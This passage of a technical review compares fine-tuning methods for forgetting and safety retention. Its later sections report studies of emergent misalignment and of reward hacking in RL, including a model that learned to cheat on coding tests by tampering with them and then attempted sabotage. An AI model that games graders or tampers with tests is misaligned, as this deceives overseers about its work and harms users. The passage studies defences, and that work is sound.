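Most of the evidence so far compares one method with plain SFT, and often one of the two has learned more. A few studies compare several methods in the same experiment. In these, replay usually reduces forgetting with little loss of learning, LoRA's results are mixed, and a better learning rate can remove most of the gap between SFT and RL. No study appears to tune RL, LoRA and replay separately and compare all three at equal levels of learning. The closest one uses models that work with images and adds replay only to RL.

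### LoRA, replay and a KL penalty in one grid

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on five writing tasks: simplifying text, replying with empathy, guessing the question behind an answer, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Each run used 1,000 examples and a rank-32 LoRA adapter with less than 0.5% as many weights as the model. Learning is the rise in similarity between the model's answers and reference answers, on a scale where the models scored about 81 before fine-tuning. Forgetting is the drop in average score on six general benchmarks.

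The researchers combined two remedies. They mixed in passages from an open collection of web text, as a substitute for Qwen's unpublished pretraining data, and added a penalty of strength $\beta$ on $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, computed on the new task's prompts. Each cell gives forgetting and then learning, averaged over the four models and five tasks.

| Replayed passages per task example | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
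|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| 1 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.2 / 0.4 |
| 7 | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

Plain LoRA severely damaged the models, and the damage was greater in larger models. The largest model lost 20.9 points, leaving its average score below the smallest model's average before training.

Replaying one passage per example cut forgetting by almost two thirds and hardly affected learning. Seven passages did little better than one. The strongest penalty prevented forgetting mainly by preventing learning. A weak penalty with equal replay beat plain LoRA on both measures, with 2.8 points of forgetting and 2.6 of learning. Compared with that combination, a penalty of 0.01 without replay reduced forgetting by 1.6 points, to 1.2, but also reduced learning by 0.8 points, to 1.8, so neither setting is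 better on both measures.

The penalty's success is surprising because Luo and colleagues found that a KL penalty on new-task prompts slowed learning without reducing forgetting, and Shi and colleagues got little benefit from one when they taught models new facts. It may have worked for Riemer and colleagues because their tasks asked for ordinary English prose, so staying close to the original model on those prompts also preserved much of its general behaviour. Results for self-generated replay also conflict. It worked well for Marek and colleagues, but Riemer and colleagues couldn't get enough variety in the generated text for it to help much.

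All the runs in the grid used a learning rate of 0.0001, so a lower rate alone might have prevented some of the damage. The grid also contains no RL, so it can only be compared with RL indirectly. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on the same six benchmarks, and both groups trained the 3-billion-weight Qwen model. In that model, equal replay with the weak penalty reduced forgetting from 14.4 points to 0.7, which looks similar to the very small losses under RL. But one group taught the model to write headlines and the other taught it chemistry, and there is no common scale for how much it learned.

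### When full fine-tuning beats LoRA

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* directly compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. The researchers had other language models rewrite Brazil's 178 official clinical guidelines as articles, paraphrases, and questions with answers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 18 million tokens of this text when one model did the rewriting, or about 70 million when four did. For the replay runs, they used full fine-tuning on a mix that was half general English web text.

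The table gives accuracy in per cent on two tests of the guidelines, and the change in percentage points on five other tests, which cover other medical questions, university entrance exams and instruction following.

| Training text | Method | True/false statements | Open questions | Change on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.4 | 27.9 | – |
| One writer | Full fine-tuning | 69.6 | 66.3 | −1.9 |
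| One writer | LoRA | 67.2 | 65.2 | −6.0 |
| One writer | Replay | 63.8 | 65.6 | −1.4 |
| Four writers | Full fine-tuning | 71.1 | 86.3 | −4.7 |
| Four writers | LoRA | 70.3 | 77.1 | −7.7 |
| Four writers | Replay | 69.2 | 80.0 | −4.5 |

LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more with every training text the researchers used. Learning less usually makes a method look better at retention, so it can't explain the extra forgetting. The researchers suspect that intruder dimensions caused it, but they didn't check for them. They don't give the rank or learning rate of the LoRA runs, and a badly chosen learning rate could have produced the same pattern.

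Replay caused the least forgetting, but here it lowered some scores by much more than it preserved others. With one writer, it reduced the loss on the other tests by half a point but lowered the score on the true/false statements by 5.8 points. With four writers, it reduced the loss by 0.2 points but lowered the score on the open questions by 6.3. Most of the other tests were in Portuguese, so replaying Portuguese text might have worked better.

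The study also includes a small comparison of SFT and RL. The researchers took the model trained on text from all four writers and taught it to judge true/false statements. SFT on answers by GPT-5.2 raised its accuracy on these statements from 71.1% to 76.4%, but lowered its score on open questions from 86.3% to 81.1%. RL, using GRPO with a rank-32 adapter, raised accuracy to 83.9% and lowered the open-question score only to 85.4%. RL therefore learned more and forgot less, although the adapter may account for part of the benefit.

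However, RL could not have replaced the training on the guidelines, because it raised the original model's score on open questions only from 27.9% to 29.4%. When a task consists of facts the model doesn't know, the model may never learn enough through RL for a comparison at equal learning.

### How much of the damage comes from the learning rate

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, change nothing about SFT except the learning rate. They prove that a training step with learning rate $\eta$, on a batch of examples with loss $L$, can raise the loss on older tasks by at most

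$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the model. A step moves the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient, so a short gradient can't change the older answers much. The length of the gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target ones, and this gap is at most proportional to $\sqrt{L}$.

With a constant learning rate, the bound is loosest at the start of training, when the loss is high. The researchers' schedule, FINCH, compensates by setting

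$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}}},$$

where $\bar{L}$ is a running average of the loss, and by capping the rate at 0.00005. If the average loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises from half of $\eta_{\text{base}}$ to twice $\eta_{\text{base}}$, unless it reaches the cap first.

The experiments used two models and three datasets: chemistry, instructions in Galician, and facts about 200 invented authors. Across the six combinations, ordinary SFT lost a total of 61.9 points on general benchmarks and FINCH lost 3.9. The table shows the results for the invented authors, with accuracy in per cent followed by the average change on four general benchmarks.

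| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 / – | 52.8 / – |
| SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / −7.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

SFT, LoRA and FINCH learned about equally well, so their forgetting can be compared fairly. LoRA forgot somewhat less than SFT, and FINCH forgot far less than either. A low learning rate throughout training also limited forgetting, but the models learned much less. This suggests that the timing of large steps matters as well as their size.

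The comparison probably makes FINCH look better than it is, though. For SFT and LoRA, the researchers chose the settings with the best accuracy on the new task, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. The lowest learning rate they tried for LoRA was 0.0002, twice the rate in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. The proof also only weakly explains the results, because it applies to plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels out differences in the length of the gradient.

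Joshi and colleagues provide the best test of whether a good learning rate can replace RL. They repeated four experiments from *Retaining by Doing*, comparing SFT at the original high learning rate, SFT at a lower rate with smaller batches, and GRPO. The table gives the gain on the new task, then the change on older tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
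|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / −33.0 | 12.1 / +0.6 | 12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / −25.9 | 18.2 / −1.6 | 21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / −24.0 | 6.2 / −2.7 | 8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / −20.8 | 24.6 / −3.9 | 21.6 / −0.3 |

The gentler settings prevented between 17 and 34 points of forgetting, so most of the reported gap between SFT and RL came from the choice of settings. RL still had a smaller advantage in some cases. In the 1-billion-weight model, it gained more on MMLU and forgot 2.6 points less. In the larger model, it gained 3.2 points more on IFEval but forgot 0.4 points more. The experiments didn't include LoRA, and Joshi and colleagues name low-rank tuning as an open question.

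On-policy data may matter more when a task is hard to learn without damage. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see the correct answer. After careful tuning, SDFT and SFT did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. But when the researchers allowed a drop of 3 points on older tasks, SDFT gained 18.5 points on questions from the American bar exam, while SFT gained 7.3.

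SDFT can also keep a model from learning a new task well. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SDFT scored 23 to 32 points lower than ordinary replay on MeetingBank, a dataset of meetings, apparently because that task required a large change in behaviour. Replaying good answers from the previous version of the model preserved old abilities without this loss.

### Why studies of LoRA disagree

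Some of the disagreement comes from unequal learning, as in Pandey's experiments, where LoRA forgot very little but had also learned little. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* compares full fine-tuning and LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned almost equally with each, and neither method consistently caused less forgetting. On MMLU, the model learned to answer 168 new questions with each method, and it lost 188 old ones with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it gained 191 and lost 264 with full fine-tuning, and gained 193 and lost 286 with LoRA.

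The learning rate can change which method forgets less. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. But when they compared the methods only at the rate where each learned best, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had also found. The learning rate can also change how adapters rank against each other. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six kinds of adapter and reports that plain LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three it forgot the most, because the researchers had selected an unusually high learning rate.

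Rank also affects forgetting, but two studies found opposite effects. Biderman and colleagues saw more forgetting at higher ranks, while Shuttleworth and colleagues saw more at low ranks when they trained on several tasks in a row. The two groups also used different models and tasks.

The amount of training has a clearer effect. In the healthcare study, training on roughly four times as much text raised LoRA's losses from 6.0 to 7.7 points and full fine-tuning's from 1.9 to 4.7. But Riemer and colleagues saw severe damage after training on only 1,000 examples.

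The starting model and the choice of tests may explain more than the rank does. Biderman and colleagues started from a base model, which had little instruction-following ability to lose, and measured retention with multiple-choice tests. Riemer and colleagues and the healthcare researchers started from instruction-tuned models and included IFEval. In the healthcare study, the methods differed most on IFEval, where LoRA lost 11.1 points and full fine-tuning lost 3.9 in the smaller run. Similarly, at the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests with free-form answers but by only 3 to 8 points on the others.

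The last possible explanation is how much the new data differ from the pretraining data. This fits Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA had an advantage in code but not in mathematics. It doesn't fit Riemer and colleagues' results as well, because simplifying articles and writing headlines can't be far from Qwen's pretraining data. The learning rate is the best-supported explanation, since several groups have changed it while holding the model and data fixed. To judge a claim that LoRA prevents forgetting, a developer needs to know which learning rates the researchers tried and whether the model had to write its own answers in the tests.

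### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

In *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared RL, LoRA and replay in one table. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on the five-task sequence that Luo and colleagues had built to show that RL forgets. They first corrected leaked answers and scoring errors in the sequence. Their RL algorithm was GSPO, which is related to GRPO and limits how much each update can change the probability of a whole answer.

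Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is accuracy on each task just after the model trained on it, averaged across tasks. The second is average accuracy on all five tasks at the end of training.

| Method | 2 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full fine-tuning | 64.3 / 43.1 | 66.4 / 46.3 | 58.2 / 40.2 |
| SFT with LoRA | 62.3 / 53.0 | 51.9 / 46.3 | 70.9 / 59.1 |
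| RL | 63.4 / 44.1 | 73.5 / 56.6 | 72.7 / 50.8 |
| RL with replay | 63.7 / 55.3 | 72.3 / 69.4 | 72.4 / 68.2 |

In the smallest and largest models, SFT with LoRA learned almost as much as RL and forgot much less. In the middle-sized model, LoRA learned too little for a fair comparison. Adding replay to RL greatly reduced forgetting at all three sizes while leaving learning almost unchanged.

Luo, Gao and colleagues kept at most 80 prompts from each earlier task for replay, favouring those on which training had changed the model's answers most. The model wrote new answers to these prompts, and a grader scored them as in ordinary RL. Replayed prompts made up an eighth to a quarter of each batch, and a KL penalty applied only to them. The benefit depended heavily on which prompts the researchers kept. They considered only prompts that the model had got wrong at least once early in training on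 the task and answered correctly only some of the time at the end. The middle-sized model's final accuracy was 69.4% with the full method, 66.6% with prompts chosen at random from those that passed this filter, 60.8% without the filter, and 56.6% without replay.

RL did better at preserving the abilities the model had before this training. Across 11 test scores from outside the sequence, the middle-sized model averaged 57.3% before training, 45.7% after SFT with full fine-tuning, 52.2% after RL and 55.5% after RL with replay. The comparison did not include LoRA. RL may protect a model's original abilities better than it protects newly learned skills, which would reconcile these results with those of Shenfeld and colleagues.

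The table can't show whether replay would have helped SFT or LoRA as much as it helped RL. It also gives only one result for each method and model size, and some results look erratic. For example, LoRA's final score on the puzzle task was 88% for the smallest model, 35% for the middle one and 95% for the largest.

*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) suggests that replay can work just as well with SFT. The researchers trained a language model to classify news, then to judge sentiment, then to extract information. With plain SFT, accuracy on news fell from 82.0% to 55.5% and accuracy on sentiment from 95.3% to 78.1%. With 10% replay, accuracy fell by only 0.8 and 1.6 points, and the model learned the last task equally well. The experiment was small, with two runs and 64 test questions per task.

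### Whether forgotten behaviour is erased or suppressed

Some of the losses in these comparisons may be reversible, although the comparisons measure a model just after training and treat every lost point as permanent. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents to create an office assistant, and then repairing the damage.

Training on the documents alone taught the model a lot but almost halved its instruction-following score. The researchers mixed in chat data, made by having the original Qwen3-8B answer general prompts, but no proportion they tried fully preserved instruction following. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still forgot.

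They then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher. The damaged model answered general chat prompts, and the teacher scored each token $y_t$ of its answers by

$$\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the damaged one. Suppose that the damaged model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the original would have given it 0.05. The score is $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. Where the two models agree, the score is zero and nothing changes. On average, this lowers $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$.

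| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled | 41 | 83 |

The repaired model had almost as much knowledge of the documents as the model trained only on them, and it followed instructions almost as well as the original model.

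Ordinary SFT on the original model's answers can cause damage instead of repairing it. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B this way, its instruction following got worse at any practical learning rate. The likely cause is the sampling noise that also affects next-token replay. The noise moves the model a little at each step, and after enough steps the saved answers no longer match what the model would write. The same process could explain why Self-SFT forgot so much in *Retaining by Doing*.

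The recovery of instruction following doesn't prove that the ability had survived, because the teacher demonstrated it again on every token. The document score is more informative. It rose from 36% to 41% during distillation, although this stage used no documents and the teacher could answer only 18% of the questions. If the rise isn't noise, the model must already have stored some facts from the documents that it couldn't use before distillation.

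*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) tests the idea more directly. A model that had learned one task almost perfectly began training on a second, and its accuracy on the first fell to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers then briefly retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on the rest. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it recovered to 96% when they did the same at the end of the second task. The retraining data didn't include the test questions, so the model had probably kept most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

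Some forgetting is temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe models that lose access to old facts as they learn new ones, regain it as training on the new facts continues, and only then start to lose the old facts for good. They attribute the early loss of access to a shift that affects all the old facts at once. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back. The later loss affects facts one by one, and they consider only this loss catastrophic.

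The lost access isn't always a formatting problem, where a model answers correctly but in a form the scoring program can't read. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, the model made 85 errors on older tasks after plain SFT, and 83 of them were valid but incorrect labels.

If much of the loss is reversible, the method that forgets least during training may not be the best choice. A developer could train heavily on new material and repair the model afterwards, as Thinking Machines did. That requires keeping a copy of the original model and knowing which abilities to restore. Until the repair is finished, users can't use the suppressed abilities, just as if they had been erased.

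## Whether keeping capabilities also keeps safety

Most comparisons of forgetting use questions about knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. Thinking Machines tested its repaired office assistant on company documents and IFEval, neither of which includes harmful requests. A model can do well on such tests and still refuse fewer harmful requests than before. Two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT gained 10 to 12 points on competition mathematics and kept almost the same scores on school mathematics. But on the largest of five safety tests, their compliance with harmful requests rose from about 10% to 28% in one model and 50% in the other.

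### Refusals after RL on mathematics and code

These figures come from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025). *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compares the two SFT models with six Qwen2.5 models trained using RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each mathematical answer or piece of code is right. The researchers gave every model 1,418 harmful prompts before and after training. The prompts came from five collections: hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety, general harmful questions, and 1,000 items from BeaverTails. One classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another judged whether the answer was harmful.

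Pooled over all prompts and models, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 after SFT. The average harmfulness score barely changed after RL (−0.02) and rose by 0.83 after SFT.

The fairest comparison is between the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives each model's percentage of harmful answers, then its accuracy on two mathematics tests.

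| | Starting model | RL | SFT (OpenThinker) | SFT (s1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Hate speech | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Controversial topics | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| Physical safety | 16.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| Harmful questions | 10.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 | 45.0 |
| MATH500 accuracy | 81.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 13.3 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

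RL did much less damage than SFT, but the model also learned almost nothing from it. Its gain on AIME, a competition with 30 questions, was one more correct answer. The SFT models are public releases that other groups trained on their own reasoning examples, so the training data differ as well as the method. A fair test would use the same problems for both methods and stop each at the same accuracy. RL also did some harm. The rise on BeaverTails from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to attribute to chance, given standard errors of about one point.

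The pooled improvement after RL is also misleading. On BeaverTails, it came entirely from two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts before RL. The harm rate rose by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points in the other four models.

Two of the six RL models improved a lot on MATH500, by 14 and 17 points, but both started from base models with no safety training and so had few refusals to lose. The two aligned models that Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics barely improved on MATH500. Another group trained a third aligned model on code. Its harm rate on BeaverTails barely changed, rising from 14.3% to 14.9%, but the group didn't report how much its coding improved. These results are encouraging for RL, but they don't show that an aligned model can learn a lot through RL and keep its refusals.

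*Retaining by Doing* might have filled this gap, because Chen and colleagues trained SFT and RL on the same prompts and included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. However, they published the safety scores only as part of an average with three tests of ability. The averages still allow a rough inference. In five of the six GRPO runs on the larger models, the average drop was at most 0.2 points, or one point in total over the five tests. A 10-point fall on one safety test would therefore have required gains of at least 9 points on the other four tests combined, which is possible but unlikely. In the remaining run, in which Llama learned to follow instructions, the average dropped by 3.4 points, or 17 in total, and the safety tests could account for the entire drop.

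### When a reward leaves safety alone

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why RL should preserve safety. They assume that each answer follows one of a limited number of paths $r$, meaning broad ways of responding. Path $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ aims for a model that multiplies the original probability of each path by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and then rescales. The change in the share of safe answers is then

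$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ the ideal result of training. The covariance is positive if rewarded paths tend to be safer than the rest, and negative if they tend to be less safe. If safety and reward are statistically independent, it is zero and safety doesn't change.

Cho and colleagues used very small values of $\beta$ (0.001 and 0.0001), so the ideal model in effect discards every unrewarded answer. Suppose that the starting model writes 100 answers to a prompt and 40 of them earn the reward:

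| Safe among the 40 rewarded | Safe among the 60 others | Safe before RL | Safe after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 57 | 95% | 95% |
| 32 | 57 | 89% | 80% |

In the top row, rewarded and unrewarded answers are equally safe, so discarding some of them does not affect safety. The bottom row could describe a coding task in which some programs pass the tests only by tampering with them. If tampering counts as unsafe, RL makes the model less safe because it rewards any program that passes.

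The researchers argue that verifiable rewards usually lead to independence, because a mathematics grader gives no reward for any answer to a harmful request. All paths then have the same weight, so the ideal model answers such requests as it did before. A real model may not, because RL on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses to answer harmful requests, even though it never trains on those requests. The theory doesn't cover this kind of side effect, which is the main worry in fine-tuning. The same reasoning would also predict that RL on one task never harms performance on another, but Luo and colleagues found that it can.

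When independence fails, the paper proves that safety changes by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between two distributions. If training only discards unrewarded answers, the bound equals $\sqrt{1/p-1}$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that earned the reward. At a $p$ of 0.9, the bound allows a change of 33 percentage points. At 0.5 or below, it allows any change at all, so it offers little assurance on a task the model has yet to learn.

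### Narrow training on bad answers

The theory suggests that the outcome depends on what the training rewards. A striking example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws in reply to ordinary programming requests. The models then also gave harmful or hateful answers to questions unrelated to code.

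Experiments by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, show how much the quality of the training answers matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples at a time from four datasets, on code, law, medicine and security, each with a good and a subtly bad set of answers. They then asked it 24 open-ended questions on general subjects, and a language model scored each reply for alignment and coherence. After training on good answers, 0% to 1.3% of replies were misaligned. After training on bad answers, 4% were misaligned for code and 20% to 26% for the other three subjects. Training on bad answers differs from context confusion, in which every training answer is appropriate to its own question.

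Restricting the update to a low rank does not prevent emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with rank-1 LoRA adapters, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% of the original. But a low-rank update can still be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) follows the same approach and sets $\alpha$ to 256 at rank 1 and 64 at rank 32, so the factor that usually scales the update, $\alpha/r$, is 256 at rank 1 and only 2 at rank 32.

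A change along a single direction may be enough to misalign a model. A rank-1 adapter always pushes a layer's output along the same line, and Soligo and colleagues found directions in the model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken misalignment across many subjects. Turner and colleagues also found that models can learn to give bad advice in only one subject if a KL penalty discourages changes elsewhere. But this narrow solution fitted the training data less well than the general one, and a little further training without the penalty made the model broadly misaligned again. Gradient descent therefore seems more likely to produce general bad behaviour because it is the easier way to fit the data.

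RL can have the same effect when the grader is flawed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used RL to train a reasoning model with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow subject, and the model became misaligned more broadly. Anthropic studied a more realistic flaw in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

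RL tends to stay close to the starting model, but if only cheating earns the reward, it still moves towards the nearest model that cheats. A developer who chooses RL because it has tended to cause less forgetting therefore needs to check that the grader can't be fooled. A rising score doesn't show this, because the score also rises when the model cheats.

### Four defences against bad training data

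A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't count on their data being good. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested four defences that such a company could apply to any dataset. All of them used a rank-32 LoRA adapter:

- A KL penalty, computed on the training data, discourages the model from changing its token probabilities.
- A feature-distance penalty (LDIFS) does the same for the model's internal activity, measured at every fifth layer.
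- Safe LoRA projects parts of the finished adapter onto directions associated with alignment.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary questions with good answers, equal to 5% of the original data.

A useful defence has to stop bad behaviour from spreading without stopping the model from learning. The researchers measured learning partly by how often the model gave bad answers in the subject it was trained on, so a high figure means it learned what the data taught. They also trained it on two harmless tasks, which were arithmetic with the meanings of plus and times swapped, and answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The first three columns below are averages over the four bad datasets, and all figures are percentages.

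| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Bad answers in training subject | Swapped arithmetic, correct | Faroese, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 10.8 | 3.3 | 20.5 | 28.6 | 43.8 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 43.9 |

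The feature-distance penalty did not help at any strength the researchers tried. Safe LoRA removed less than half of the misalignment, although it had worked well against direct harmful requests in earlier studies. It also nearly halved the rate of bad answers in the training subject, which fits the suspicion that it protects partly by shrinking the update.

The KL penalty prevented the most misalignment but severely restricted learning. The model couldn't learn the swapped arithmetic at all, presumably because the penalty is largest where the right answer is one the starting model would almost never give. It learned Faroese without difficulty, so the penalty may restrict learning much less on realistic tasks. Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.03 let the model learn almost as much from the bad data as it did without a penalty, but 10.7% of its general answers were misaligned.

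Interleaving protected the model nearly as well and barely reduced learning, but it could make replies incoherent. Incoherent replies didn't count as misaligned, so a defence could look good simply by producing more of them. With 5% ordinary data, incoherence was about the same as with no defence, so it doesn't explain that result. With 20%, however, between 24% and 33% of general answers were incoherent.

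In later experiments, the researchers reduced this problem by having the starting model write the answers to the interleaved questions. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With 5% interleaved data, about 5% of the model's general answers were misaligned, whether the interleaved answers came from the dataset or the model itself, compared with 30% when there was no defence. However, 7.4% of its general answers were incoherent when the interleaved answers came from the dataset, compared with 1.8% when the model had written them. Shi and colleagues had likewise found that replaying a model's own answers preserved its abilities better than replaying answers from a dataset.

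The 1% share that is often enough when replaying pretraining text was not enough here. With 1% ordinary data from the dataset, 10% of the smaller model's general answers and 21% of the larger model's were still misaligned.

The later experiments also included two defences that deliberately bring out the bad behaviour during training. Inoculation prompting tells the model to behave badly while it trains and leaves out the instruction afterwards. Persona steering adds a direction associated with malice to the model's internal activity during training and then removes it. The idea is that the model learns less of a trait that something else already supplies. In the larger model, inoculation prompting reduced misaligned general answers to 4.5% and persona steering to 0.6%. Bad answers in the training subject also fell, from 44% to 32% with inoculation prompting and 13% with persona steering,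 so persona steering in particular also suppressed much of what the model would have learned from the data.

The researchers also tested most of these defences during harmless RL to measure their side effects. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO, using three random seeds. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems was 66% before training.

| Addition to GRPO | Accuracy after training (%) |
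|---|---|
| None | 90.7 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 91.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 91.0 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 87.7 |
| KL penalty, strength 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Persona steering, full strength | 38.3 |

Interleaving again had no downside, but this experiment didn't use a faulty grader, so it can't show whether interleaving would prevent the misalignment that OpenAI and Anthropic observed under RL.

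The results with bad data also have limits. Every task example in those runs was bad, whereas a real dataset is more likely to contain a few bad answers among many good ones. All the models came from the Qwen family, and most scores rest on a single training run. The researchers chose each defence's strength partly by its results on the same bad datasets.

### What each protection takes for granted

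The methods with the best record of preserving capabilities mostly depend on a good training signal to keep the model safe. RL needs a grader that rewards only acceptable answers. A model trained with LoRA and SFT learns whatever behavior is in the data, and even a rank-1 adapter can make it broadly misaligned. The evidence that lower learning rates preserve refusals comes from fine-tuning on harmless data. A low enough rate would presumably limit the damage from bad data too, but it might do so by preventing the model from learning, as the strong KL penalty did.

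The defences that worked when the training data were bad all used an outside standard of good behaviour. The KL penalty uses the starting model, interleaving uses a set of good answers, and SafeGrad, which still worked when a quarter of the task data was harmful, uses both. These methods can work with harmful task data, but only if the standard is sound. A KL penalty will preserve any bad behaviour in the starting model, and a developer must be sure that the interleaved examples are good.

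The standard also has to cover the situations where the model might fail. Ordinary questions and answers worked against emergent misalignment because the tests used ordinary questions. The interleaved data contained no harmful requests, and Kaczér and colleagues didn't test whether including some would preserve the model's response to such requests. Refusal examples have the opposite gap. Bakman and colleagues found that thousands of them failed to prevent bad advice about privacy. Anthropic's model behaved well in conversation after safety training but not always as an agent, which suggests that the examples must also match the setting. A developer who doubts the task data would therefore need clean examples of ordinary answers, refusals and any agentic work the model will do, and would have to test each separately.

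## What each method costs, who can use it and which can be combined

A developer needs a grader to use RL and control over the training loss to add a KL penalty. Adding a few hundred safety examples to SFT takes almost no extra compute, while RL can take more than ten times as much as SFT on the same prompts.

### What each method requires

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service uploads data, and sometimes a grader, and gets a model they can query but not inspect. The provider controls the weights, the training program and usually the original training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the weights and the training but rarely has the data used to make the model safe.

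| Method | Main requirements | Can a hosted customer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| RL | A grader, and a model that sometimes succeeds | If the service offers RL |
| SFT on answers resampled each epoch | The same, plus repeated rounds of training | If the service can resume from a tuned model |
| SFT with LoRA | Reference answers | If the service offers LoRA |
| Replay | Reference answers, and earlier data or a substitute | Yes, by adding it to the upload |
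| Safety examples | Reference answers, and harmful requests with safe answers | Yes, if they pass the provider's screening |
| KL penalty | The starting model's probabilities and control of the loss | Only if the provider builds it in |
| Safe LoRA | Weights of an aligned and an unaligned version | Only if the provider applies it |
| SafeGrad | Safety examples, the starting model's probabilities and access to gradients | Only if the provider builds it in |

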